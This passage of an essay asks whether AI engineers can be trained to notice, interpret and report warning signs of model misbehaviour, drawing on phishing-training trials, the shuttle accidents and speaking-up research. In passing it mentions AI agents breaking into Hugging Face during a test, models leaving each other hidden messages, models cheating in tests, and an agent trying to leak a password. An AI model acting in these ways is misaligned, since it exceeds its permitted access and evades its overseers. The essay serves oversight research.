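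Rarity can also make people more willing to call something a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a paper on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones, explains that the direction of the effect can depend on feedback. When targets are rare, people who learn after each case whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to call something a target, while people who get no feedback may start to broaden what they count as one. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes a well-known experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorting blue dots from purple ones began to call purple dots blue once blue dots became scarce.

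In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the reluctance appeared when people got feedback. Without feedback, it disappeared or, if anything, weakly reversed. A set of images with rare targets and feedback also left people more reluctant in the next set. The study found no sign that expertise changed any of this, but its measure of expertise was crude.

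AI engineers are in neither of these situations. When an engineer flags a transcript and someone investigates, the engineer usually learns that it was harmless. If they pass over a dangerous one, nobody tells them, perhaps until there is an incident, so almost all their feedback is about false alarms. My guess is that this raises thresholds more often than it lowers them, because each investigation that finds nothing makes an engineer a little less likely to bother next time. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the hacking test continue on 27 June may have seen many investigations end that way.

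The effect is hard to remove. The paper on individual differences describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of cases in which targets were common and people got feedback. This also produced more false alarms, as expected if it worked by lowering the threshold.

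Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by adding known targets to the task and telling people afterwards whether they had been right. An employer could do something similar by planting fake anomalies in real work. But people mainly got better at finding the kind of target that the researchers had inserted most often. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look for that target's features, rather than searching more items or lowering their threshold for calling something a target. Similarly, an engineer who practises on models that cheat in tests may get quicker at spotting cheating but not at spotting agents that leave each other messages.

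### What happened when employers tested their staff

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Each month the centre sent every employee one of ten imitation phishing emails. It divided staff at random into five groups of just under 4,000. In four groups, clicking the link in the email led to a training page, and in the fifth it led to an error page without any advice.

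Staff also had to take a yearly online security course. Those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. Because the course was compulsory, Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison and assumed that any benefit would fade. They would therefore have missed a benefit that lasted undiminished for more than a year. Such a lasting benefit seems unlikely, since in earlier studies they review, people's scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within about five months.

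The training page had a small effect. On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a false notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Trials therefore need an untrained group, because a company that sends a hard email in January and an easy one in June will see clicks fall sharply, whatever training it gave in between. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

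The effect may have been small because few staff read the training. More than half of the visits to the training page lasted under ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. Volunteers in laboratory studies, by contrast, often spend several minutes on the material. The trial is therefore strong evidence about training pages that pop up while people are trying to do something else, but much weaker evidence about what people would learn if they paid attention.

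Two of the training pages were static and two were interactive, with questions that employees had to answer. Among people in the interactive groups, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. Each additional static session that someone completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

Chance did not decide who finished a session, so these results don't establish that interactive training works and static training backfires. The people who finish may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that, if so, those who finished the static page should have done better too. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because employees could finish the static page by scrolling down and pressing a button, whereas the interactive page required an answer to every question and so may have picked out more conscientious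 people. The static result may also simply reflect who gets the opportunity to complete several sessions, since only people who keep clicking do. When the researchers compared whole groups, which were assigned at random, all four types of page gave similar results.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), an earlier study, found that training after a click could do harm. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company with logistics, finance and transport businesses each received eight simulated phishing emails. A randomly chosen half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The gap was larger for dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, with 2,730 against 2,155.

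Lain and colleagues surveyed some of the staff to find out why. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. People who think someone else is catching the dangerous emails have less reason to look for them. This explanation is plausible, but only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey. The training was also voluntary, so the result may not apply to mandatory courses.

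The same trial also tested short warnings placed on top of suspicious emails, so that employees didn't have to rely on remembering a course. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for a similar number who saw a short warning. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not help significantly more. The company put these warnings only on its imitation emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test, but the drop of nearly two thirds is still far larger than any the training achieved.

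Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller trial by the same group in which training did bring a small improvement, but no larger than that from an email that only warned of consequences for failing future tests. This means the training was probably making people warier rather than teaching them to tell emails apart.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) largely avoided the problem of unread training. They analysed 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, all of whom had completed everything the study required. Most had taken a compulsory lecture with a quiz, and half of those had also done interactive exercises. Everyone received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training.

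| Group | Employees | Clicked the link | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lecture | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lecture and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Rozema and Davis take this as confirmation that the training does not work, which is more than their data can support. The untrained group was small, because the company needed most of its staff to complete training that year, and it produced only about 45 clicks. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that training could have lowered the click rate by up to 2 percentage points or raised it by up to 3.5. The comparison between the two kinds of training is much more reliable, because each group had about 6,000 people, and it suggests that the exercises added very little.

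Rozema and Davis graded their emails for difficulty, and 7.0% of recipients clicked on the easy ones compared with 15.0% on the hard ones. Relative to its effect on easy emails, training seemed to cut clicks on hard ones by more than nine percentage points. They dismiss this as marginal, although the overall test for such a pattern gave a p-value of 0.014, below the usual 0.05 cut-off. I wouldn't put much weight on it either, because there were so few clicks in the untrained group. But the result deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because hard emails are the ones that resemble an ambiguous warning sign. A trial with a larger untrained group could settle whether training helps more with them.

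Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested a brief message instead of a course. The message was meant to provoke cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs. The researchers included it in some copies of a staff survey at a large Norwegian hospital, then sent staff an imitation phishing email. Fourteen of the 32 people who had seen the message clicked, compared with 22 of the 34 who had answered the survey without it.

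That is 44% against 65%, a large difference if it is real. But there was no significant difference between the groups in the main statistical test, which also included 753 staff who had not answered the survey. With so few people, the result is consistent with anything from no effect to a large one. These people were also the small minority of staff who chose to answer a survey.

The effects of training in these trials range from slight harm to slight benefit, which is consistent with the uncertain effect on behaviour in the review by Prümmer and colleagues. None of the trials measured whether training made staff ignore or report more genuine emails, so none provides the value of F that signal detection theory requires. The 1.7-point improvement at UC San Diego Health could therefore come from sharper judgement or from people clicking on fewer links of every kind.

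### Are clicks the wrong thing to count?

Defenders of phishing training can reply that click rates are the wrong measure. With thousands of employees, somebody will always click. A quick report from somebody else protects the company, because the security team can then remove the email from everyone's inbox. On this view, training could be worthwhile even if it never prevented a click.

Good evidence supports the first half of that argument. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. About 10% of reports of imitation phishing emails arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Staff kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months. Of the emails they reported, 68% were phishing, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report.

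The security team could handle the reports because software sorted them first. Of the 7,191 reported emails that were not part of the study, people had to judge only 689, or about one and a half a day for a company with about 21,000 users of the reporting button. In the last five months, staff reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns.

All this worked even though most employees reported nothing. Those who used computers most broadly in their jobs reported 22% of the imitation emails they received, and others reported far fewer. Low individual rates are enough because a phishing campaign reaches many people at once. In the study by Rozema and Davis, the reporting rate among untrained staff was 8.9%. At that rate, if recipients decide independently, the chance that at least one reports an email is 61% with ten recipients and almost certain with a hundred.

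There is much less evidence for the second half of the argument, that training increases reporting. Ho and colleagues did not study reports, because staff at the medical centre had several ways to make them. Rozema and Davis found reporting rates of 9.7% among trained staff and 8.9% among untrained staff. The untrained group was small, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5. A rise of that size would be well worth having, so the defenders of training may still be right, but this trial neither supports nor refutes them.

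Training also did not clearly make reports faster. Rozema and Davis checked whether the first report of each email came before the first click, since a later report may be too late. It did for 9 of the 17 emails that were both reported and clicked. The share was 67% for untrained staff, 75% for staff who had only heard the lecture, and 29% for those who had also done the exercises. With so few emails, the apparent harm from the exercises is probably noise.

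Feedback might increase reporting more than a course does. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees who received confirmation that they had caught a malicious email went on to report more. The researchers had assigned employees to groups at random, but they counted people who had only ever reported harmless emails as having received no positive feedback, even if those people were in the group eligible for it. These employees may have been less able or less keen reporters from the start, which would make the feedback look more effective than it was.

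### How far phishing resembles odd model behaviour

The sender of a simulated phishing email knows it is fake, so researchers can score every click or report as right or wrong. Odd transcripts are harder to score because their correct interpretation is often unknown for weeks and sometimes disputed. Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' break-ins between July and September, even though it had the full records. Researchers could test engineers on old transcripts whose meaning is now settled and calculate d′ from their answers. But the settled cases are likely to be the easier ones, so engineers would do better on the test than they do at work.

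Reporting in phishing trials is also strong because many people receive the same email. If a hundred people receive it, any one of them can report it, but a transcript from a test run at an AI company may have one reader or none. With one reader, the chance of a report in the earlier calculation is 8.9%. A company could assign several engineers to the same transcript, but this would cost far more than emailing a hundred people who are already reading their inboxes.

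A report button also removes much of the effort of reporting. The employee presses it and the email goes to a team that checks it. An engineer who sees an unexpected file may have to work out which team is responsible, find the relevant lines and explain in writing why they look wrong. If employees with a button report only about one suspicious email in ten, there is little reason to expect engineers without one to report a larger share of warning signs.

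There are some reasons to expect training to work better on AI engineers than on the people in these trials. Most of those people were hospital, shop, logistics or office workers for whom security was a distraction from their jobs. Reading logs and finding out why a model misbehaves is much closer to an AI engineer's ordinary work, and engineers might finish a training session that a nurse on a busy ward would close at once. Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies of specialised IT workers, such as software engineering firms.

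The biggest difference between the two tasks is that ignoring a phishing email is harmless, while ignoring an odd line in a log leaves the danger in place. So a course that makes employees warier gives some protection against phishing even if they get no better at recognizing it. A careful engineer has to stop, open more records and perhaps interrupt a colleague, all of which take time that clicking on fewer links does not. Even the small reductions in clicks at UC San Diego Health may therefore overstate what a similar course would do for people who read logs.

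## Interpreting: why people explain anomalies away, and whether that can be changed

Responders had already noticed the anomaly when OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June 2026. The best record of how people explain away an anomaly they have noticed is from the American space shuttle program, because two official inquiries reconstructed the decisions flight by flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied those decisions and called the pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept an anomaly as normal because it has not yet caused harm. This can happen without a cover-up, and Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the faults that later destroyed two shuttles. Managers and engineers followed the rules, and each decision to keep flying made sense to them at the time.

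### How damage to the O-rings became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty protected them from the heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. By that original standard, any burn mark on a ring meant the joint was not working as designed.

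| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Thiokol suspected holes in the putty and began testing it; the damage did not come up at NASA's top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged two main rings | Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory |
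| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed main rings and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | Engineers decided that a weak leak test had let a bad ring through, and made the test stronger |

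The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the loss of Challenger with that of Columbia 17 years later, treats the first acceptance of O-ring damage as the turning point. Engineers had been able to ask whether a ring was undamaged, as the design required, but now they asked whether new damage was worse than damage a shuttle had already survived. Each safe return then made a wider range of damage look survivable. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan said that engineers "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

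In 1984 the accepted range of damage was first expressed as a number. NASA approved further flights based on a gap of five thousandths of an inch, slightly more than the thickness of a sheet of paper, between the calculated maximum and the laboratory result. The damage from April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the Commission that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and that this one had not.

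Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to Mulloy that the ring had failed in the rocket's nozzle joint, but NASA relied on the same kind of calculation for the joints between the rocket's segments. If the calculation was wrong in one place, she suggested, it was at least suspect in the other. Mulloy replied that the stronger leak test, already in use on the segment joints, guaranteed a ring that could seal. His answer was specific and may have been right about the nozzle ring, but it meant that nobody had to rethink the segment joints, one of which later failed on Challenger.

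Mulloy responded to the April damage in July 1985 by imposing a launch constraint, a formal requirement to resolve a problem or justify flying with it, but he then waived it for every later flight. That same month, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that the same failure in a segment joint could kill the crew. He called the earlier policy of flying "without fear of failure" mistaken. So six months before the accident, at least one well-placed engineer had interpreted the damage as dangerous and said so in writing.

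### Why the harmless explanation was convincing

Vaughan describes three patterns in the evidence that made the danger hard to see. After a flight with joint damage, the next often had less damage or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The worst damage occurred in unusual circumstances, such as the cold in January 1985, so engineers thought it unlikely to recur. As damage became common, it began to look normal for the joint.

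Engineers also had a partial explanation for the damage, which can be more reassuring than none. They knew that the leak test blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA kept the higher pressure because it gave more assurance that the rings would seal. Much of the damage therefore had a known and apparently tolerable cause, which made it easier to overlook a second cause.

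The second cause was cold, which can be roughly checked using the Commission's list of flights. Before Challenger's last flight, 15 flights had used the highest leak-test pressure on the segment joints. All four with joints below 65°F came back with erosion, soot or heat marks on the O-rings in those joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance of all four cold flights being among the six damaged ones. This calculation benefits from hindsight, including in the choice of 65°F, and one of the four cold flights took place only 16 days before the accident. Still, someone could do it in an hour with a list of flights, provided they included the undamaged ones and asked what else could explain the pattern.

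Thiokol also had some relevant test results. In 1985 its engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint does at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F when it launched. Despite these tests, Thiokol had no data on how cold affected erosion, and the Columbia board found that getting such data had stayed a low priority because another cold spell seemed unlikely.

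NASA knew this history and still repeated it. After Challenger, the agency replaced managers, recorded every anomaly and analysed trends. It also began to label anomalies "in-family" if they fell within previous experience, so that engineers could concentrate on the rest. But foam had struck the shuttle on many flights without disaster, so foam strikes became "in-family" and got less attention. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster, and managers gave the event a lower status than earlier strikes of its kind. Columbia launched three months later and was lost to a foam strike.

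AI companies could easily make the same mistake with a category such as "known behaviour" on an incident form. The category would save time, but it records how often people have seen something, not how dangerous it is.

### Near misses as successes and as narrow escapes

Two accidents at one agency are not enough to show whether people in general treat surviving a risk as evidence that it was safe. Tinsley, a management researcher at Georgetown University, argues that organisations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of poor leadership, but that more basic psychology also plays a part. She and her colleagues have tested this in experiments since the 2000s.

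In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as favourably after a near miss as after a success, and significantly less favourably after a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so the participants, including those from NASA, were largely judging the outcome.

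The second set of studies looked at what people do next, and found that those who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often. In one study, according to the paper's electronic companion, students planned the daily operations of a simulated vehicle and received estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. Everyone saw the failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses.

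Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the statistical risk, which a person can calculate, from the felt risk. Participants' felt risk dropped, though they had not necessarily concluded that failure was less probable. A quiz after training would miss this change. An engineer might correctly write that an agent has a 5% chance of causing damage, both before and after three lucky escapes, and yet be much more willing to let it run afterwards. The finding is also evidence against the idea that participants were simply learning from experience, since someone who had learned that the danger was smaller should have lowered their estimate of the probability.

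How people interpret a near miss affects the risks they take afterwards. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes, which found that people who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated future danger and took more risks. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association for occupational health specialists, calls these near misses "resilient" because the person thinks the system coped. It calls a near miss "vulnerable" when the person sees that only luck prevented the accident.

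One event can support both readings. Suppose an agent tries to send a password to an outside address, but it mistypes the address and the network also blocks the message. Either would have kept the password from leaking, but only the block is reassuring. An incident summary that mentions only the block will probably leave its readers feeling safer than they should.

However, according to AIHA's summary of the research, vulnerable near misses left people only about as cautious as those who had heard of no near miss, while resilient ones substantially reduced the precautions people took. Telling engineers how close an incident came to disaster may therefore only prevent false reassurance, without making them more careful than they were to begin with. A course built on reassuring stories could leave them less careful than if they had taken no course.

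### What changed the reading at NASA

*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies in which MBA students and NASA managers and contractors received subtle cues stressing accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk. Participants who received the cues examined near misses more critically. Such cues cost almost nothing, but research on subtle cues of this kind has a poor record of replication in psychology. Participants also received them shortly before making their judgements, so the effect may not last, and people may stop noticing the cues if they appear in every weekly e-mail.

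There is also some evidence from real projects. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers, 2016) analysed a database of anomaly reports from NASA's uncrewed missions. Projects reported more near misses when the organisation had a stronger safety climate, meaning that people believed safety was a real priority. They also reported more when the project's stakes were higher. Each factor had its own effect, and the two interacted.

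The records alone could have other explanations. A project with a strong safety climate may also have more staff to write reports, or a manager who insists on them. People may also have recognised near misses all along and only later felt able to mention them, which would be a change in reporting rather than interpreting. The researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments, in which safety climate and high stakes each made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. This is more encouraging than a rise in reports alone, because telling the two apart is closer to sensitivity than to a lower threshold.

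The researchers varied the organisation's message about safety. They did not test a course or compare different wordings of the report form. They conclude that organisations can improve recognition with messages that emphasise a positive safety climate. In an experiment, such a message is a few sentences on a page, but at work it competes with everything else that managers do. Before both accidents, NASA's managers were also telling staff, through budgets and launch dates, that the schedule mattered. If an AI company praises caution in a training video and then celebrates whoever ships a model fastest, its engineers will probably believe that speed matters more.

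Stakes may be easier to communicate honestly. An engineer who reads logs from a small test run can reasonably think that little depends on them. If the same behaviour would be dangerous in a model with access to the company's network, telling the engineer so gives them a reason to look again.

### Practice in doubting the first explanation

Training could also target the reasoning itself. Doctors use the term "premature closure" for the mistake of settling on a diagnosis and no longer looking for others. Some courses teach doctors about this and similar biases. Others have them work through a case again and list the findings that do not fit their first diagnosis, along with what else might explain those findings.

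In trials of such training, explaining biases in the abstract has generally done little to improve diagnosis, whereas a structured second look at the case in hand has sometimes corrected errors. Most of these trials used written cases, often with students or junior doctors, so there is much less evidence that the gains reach real patients. People reading a written case also know that there is something to diagnose. An engineer on call has no such prompt, and often the hard part is realising that a familiar alert deserves a second look.

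Park and Tangirala (2025), in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, recommend training employees to recognise ambiguous threats. They attribute silence about such threats to mental overload and a habit of leaving decisions to leaders. Training could plausibly address both, which is a reason to try it but not evidence that it works. A course could also add to the overload if engineers had to remember forty kinds of model misbehaviour.

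Training engineers to look for a test that can distinguish between explanations seems more promising than warning them to keep an open mind. For example, if a colleague's repair to the grader caused the coding model's score to jump from 61 to 88 overnight, last week's version of the model should also score much higher on today's grader. If it still scores about 61, the repair did not cause the jump. That check might take an hour, and it works whether or not the engineer is suspicious by nature.

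Boisjoly's case shows that better interpretation is not always enough on its own. He correctly identified the danger and put it in writing, and the shuttle kept flying. More people who could reason as he did might have changed the outcome at NASA, but only if the managers who approved each launch had given their reasoning more weight than they gave his.

### When it really is nothing

A good counterargument is that most anomalies are harmless, so someone who assumes the next one is harmless will usually be right. Airline crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, according to the management researcher Peter Madsen, quoted by Newswise, and very few of these errors lead to an accident. An airline that grounded an aircraft after every such error would have to do so after most of its flights. From his study of 64 American airlines between 1990 and 2007,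 Madsen concludes only that airlines should learn from more of these events, which does not require stopping for all of them.

NASA was in a similar position. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and engineers expected many anomalies on every mission. They still halted flights, sometimes for months, when a fault such as a cracked fuel duct clearly threatened the vehicle. The Columbia board concluded that O-ring damage looked like a minor nuisance by comparison, and that people recognised its importance only afterwards.

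Harmless outcomes are also evidence. Suppose an odd behaviour is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes damage one time in ten. After 20 occurrences without damage, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen from 50% to about 11%. The chance that the next occurrence causes damage is about 1.1%, so an engineer who has become less worried has reasoned correctly.

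Whether to ignore the behaviour is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much damage a wrong decision would do. Suppose an investigation takes one working day and would prevent the damage. If the damage would take 20 days to repair, then after a single harmless occurrence, ignoring the behaviour has a lower expected loss than investigating it. If the damage were equivalent to losing 1,000 days, the expected loss from ignoring the behaviour would still be about 11 days after 20 harmless occurrences, and would fall below one day only after 44 in a row.

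NASA had flown far too few flights to justify that confidence. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 straight successes was still 79%, so the record was almost no help in deciding between their estimate and the managers'. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 25, roughly the historical rate for solid-fuel rockets, the chance would be 38%.

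Feynman also objected that counting safe landings ignored the most useful information. Nobody had designed the rings to erode, so erosion showed that the joint was behaving in a way its builders did not understand. Officials noted that gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety margin left, even though it is still standing. He also found that the data points behind the erosion formula were scattered, some at twice the value the formula gave. Twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches would be 0.180 inches, well beyond the 0.095 inches that the laboratory had tested.

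Feynman compared continued flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Columbia board objected that this comparison is fair only in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows that death is possible, and NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way. The board is right about what most of them believed. But Feynman was writing about what the evidence could support, and Boisjoly had drawn much the same conclusion from it before the Challenger accident.

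A run of harmless cases is also a poor guide when conditions change. The coldest launch before Challenger's last had joints at 53°F, so no earlier flight had tested the O-rings anywhere near 31°F. AI companies often change conditions by training a more capable model, giving an agent new tools or connecting a test to a different network. A hundred harmless port sweeps by last year's model are good evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about a new one that is better at hacking.

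## Reporting: what training to speak up achieves in medicine, aviation and industry

Roger Boisjoly told his managers what he thought the O-ring damage meant, but many people who suspect a danger keep it to themselves. Employers in aviation, medicine and industry have spent decades training their staff to speak up. The most useful evidence on whether this training works comes from medicine, where researchers have taught thousands of doctors to report suspicions and then counted the reports.

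### What safety training achieves in general

Reviews of workplace safety training cover a wide range of courses, on subjects from office chairs to pesticides. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, pooled 157 studies and found that training improved learning by 1.18, the use of that learning at work by 0.61, and indicators of safety itself by 0.26, on the same scale as *d*. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre, likens a *d* of 0.2 to the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and 0.8 to the difference between 13- and 18-year-olds.

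Training generally had weaker effects when it was meant to protect outsiders rather than employees. Safety training for most AI engineers would also be meant to protect outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the engineers running the test were in no danger themselves.

*The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2022) separates two kinds of safe behaviour. Compliance means doing what the rules require, such as wearing a helmet. Participation means taking initiative, such as by promoting a safety programme or suggesting an improvement. If no rule requires an engineer to report an odd line in a log, reporting it is participation. Across 100 groups of workers, training had an effect of 0.87 on knowledge but only 0.25 on participation, the smallest of the five effects measured. The participation figure may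 be too high, because 59 of the groups had no untrained group for comparison.

In the randomised trials that Robson and colleagues reviewed, the median effect was 1.09 on behaviour and −0.04 on health. Six of the 13 behaviour estimates come from one study of Swedish office workers, but counting each study only once gives a similar median of about 1.16. A bigger limitation is that half of the six behaviour studies taught people to set up and use a computer workstation properly, and none measured whether anyone reported a concern.

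Burke and colleagues have argued for hands-on training since 2006, when they pooled 95 studies of nearly 21,000 workers. In a follow-up with 113 studies (Burke, 2011), hands-on training was considerably more effective than lectures or online courses where the hazards were severe. Robson and colleagues object to the method of the 2006 review, which averaged the results for each type of training and then compared the averages. Studies of lectures and simulators differ in their workers, hazards and measurements, and any of these differences could produce a gap between the averages. In trials that compared two methods directly, the more engaging one had a median effect on behaviour of only 0.06. But that figure comes from three studies of single-session courses, two of them very short, so it is weak evidence about longer practice.

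Very few studies count accidents, and Hutchinson and colleagues found just three. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, includes two good controlled studies of training. In one, accidents fell among Swedish telephone repair workers over two years. In the other, teaching young workers to handle box cutters reduced cuts only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

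### Crew resource management

Airlines were among the first employers to teach staff to challenge a superior. In December 1978, a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. American investigators concluded that the other two crew members had either not grasped how little fuel remained or failed to get their concern across to him. The next year, NASA held a workshop on such accidents, and airlines then developed crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use everything their members know.

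CRM courses cover workload, decisions and communication. Junior crew members learn to state a concern in steps: get the captain's attention, say what is wrong, propose a solution and ask for a decision. Captains learn to invite and respond to these challenges. Crews typically practise in a flight simulator and then discuss their performance with an instructor. They repeat the training regularly throughout their careers.

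In 2008 O'Connor, Salas and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of crew resource management (CRM) training and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Salas and colleagues had earlier reviewed 58 evaluations and reached broadly favourable conclusions, but could not establish whether CRM made flying safer. Accidents are too rare for any single airline to detect a change, and airlines adopted CRM in the same decades as they bought more reliable aircraft and better warning systems.

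Trained crews still often stay silent. Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, where CRM training is legally required, and reported in 2012 that they had spoken up in only about half of the situations where they had a safety concern. Their reasons for silence included fear of damaging relationships and of being punished. The figure might have been much lower without CRM, and people may misremember when they stayed silent. Still, AI companies should not expect an annual course to do better than decades of compulsory training in an industry where people who stay silent may themselves die in a crash.

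### Speaking up in the operating theatre

Hospitals borrowed many of these ideas. CRICO, which insures hospitals and doctors affiliated with Harvard, recommends that each workplace agree on a standard way to raise concerns. One method, called CUS, gives staff three phrases of increasing force: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". Everyone has to know the phrases, because a surgeon who has never heard of CUS may not recognize "I'm uncomfortable" as a warning.

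Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested whether training makes people more likely to use such methods. They randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions to attend a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation.

During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave the participants a reason to object. The researchers watched the videos and found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three events.

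Raemer and colleagues conclude that education alone was ineffective, which slightly overstates their result. With about 35 people in each group, the trial rules out a large effect but may have missed a modest one. If 40% of untrained anaesthetists had spoken up, for example, the workshop would have had to raise the figure to about 73% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

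In discussions afterwards, participants most often mentioned uncertainty about the issue as an obstacle to speaking up. They also mentioned stereotypes about other people on the team, familiarity with the person they would be challenging, respect for that person's experience, and the reaction they expected. Participants said familiarity could also help, so knowing a colleague well can make an objection easier or more awkward. Getting a second opinion helped too. An engineer who is unsure about a log could likewise ask a colleague to read the relevant lines before deciding whether to report them.

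Uncertainty is a particular problem when training AI engineers to report ambiguous signs. A speaking-up course can teach people how to word an objection, but they still have to judge whether there is a problem. CRICO's three phrases, for example, work best for someone who already believes that the patient is in danger.

Results with trainee doctors have been better. Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart found that teaching improved the way trainees spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. Trainees may have had more to learn than experienced anaesthetists. They had also met a similar case before the teaching, so part of the improvement may have come from practice with the simulator. In 2020, O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve speaking up and related behaviour in health care. They found mixed results, and much of the evidence came from questionnaires and simulations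 rather than from what staff did on the ward.

### Teaching doctors to report a suspicion

Drug regulators depend on doctors to report suspected side effects, because a trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a reaction that affects one person in 20,000. Suppose a patient develops a rash a week after starting a new medicine. The cause may be the medicine, an infection or a new washing powder. The doctor cannot prove which, but can report the rash without proof. A national or regional centre collects the reports and looks for patterns that no single doctor could see.

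An engineer with an odd transcript is in much the same position. They have no proof either, they usually aren't required to report what they saw, and its importance may become clear only when someone compares it with other reports. At OpenAI, the team that saw the message board in late May and the responders who identified it on 27 June each had part of the evidence.

Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, ran a cluster-randomised trial with all 6,451 doctors in the public health service in northern Portugal. They randomly assigned training to areas rather than to individual doctors, which made it less likely that trained doctors would pass on what they had learned to the untrained group. In four areas, with 1,388 doctors, the researchers offered one-hour visits built around gaps that an earlier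 study had found in doctors' knowledge and attitudes. Doctors in the other 11 areas received no visit.

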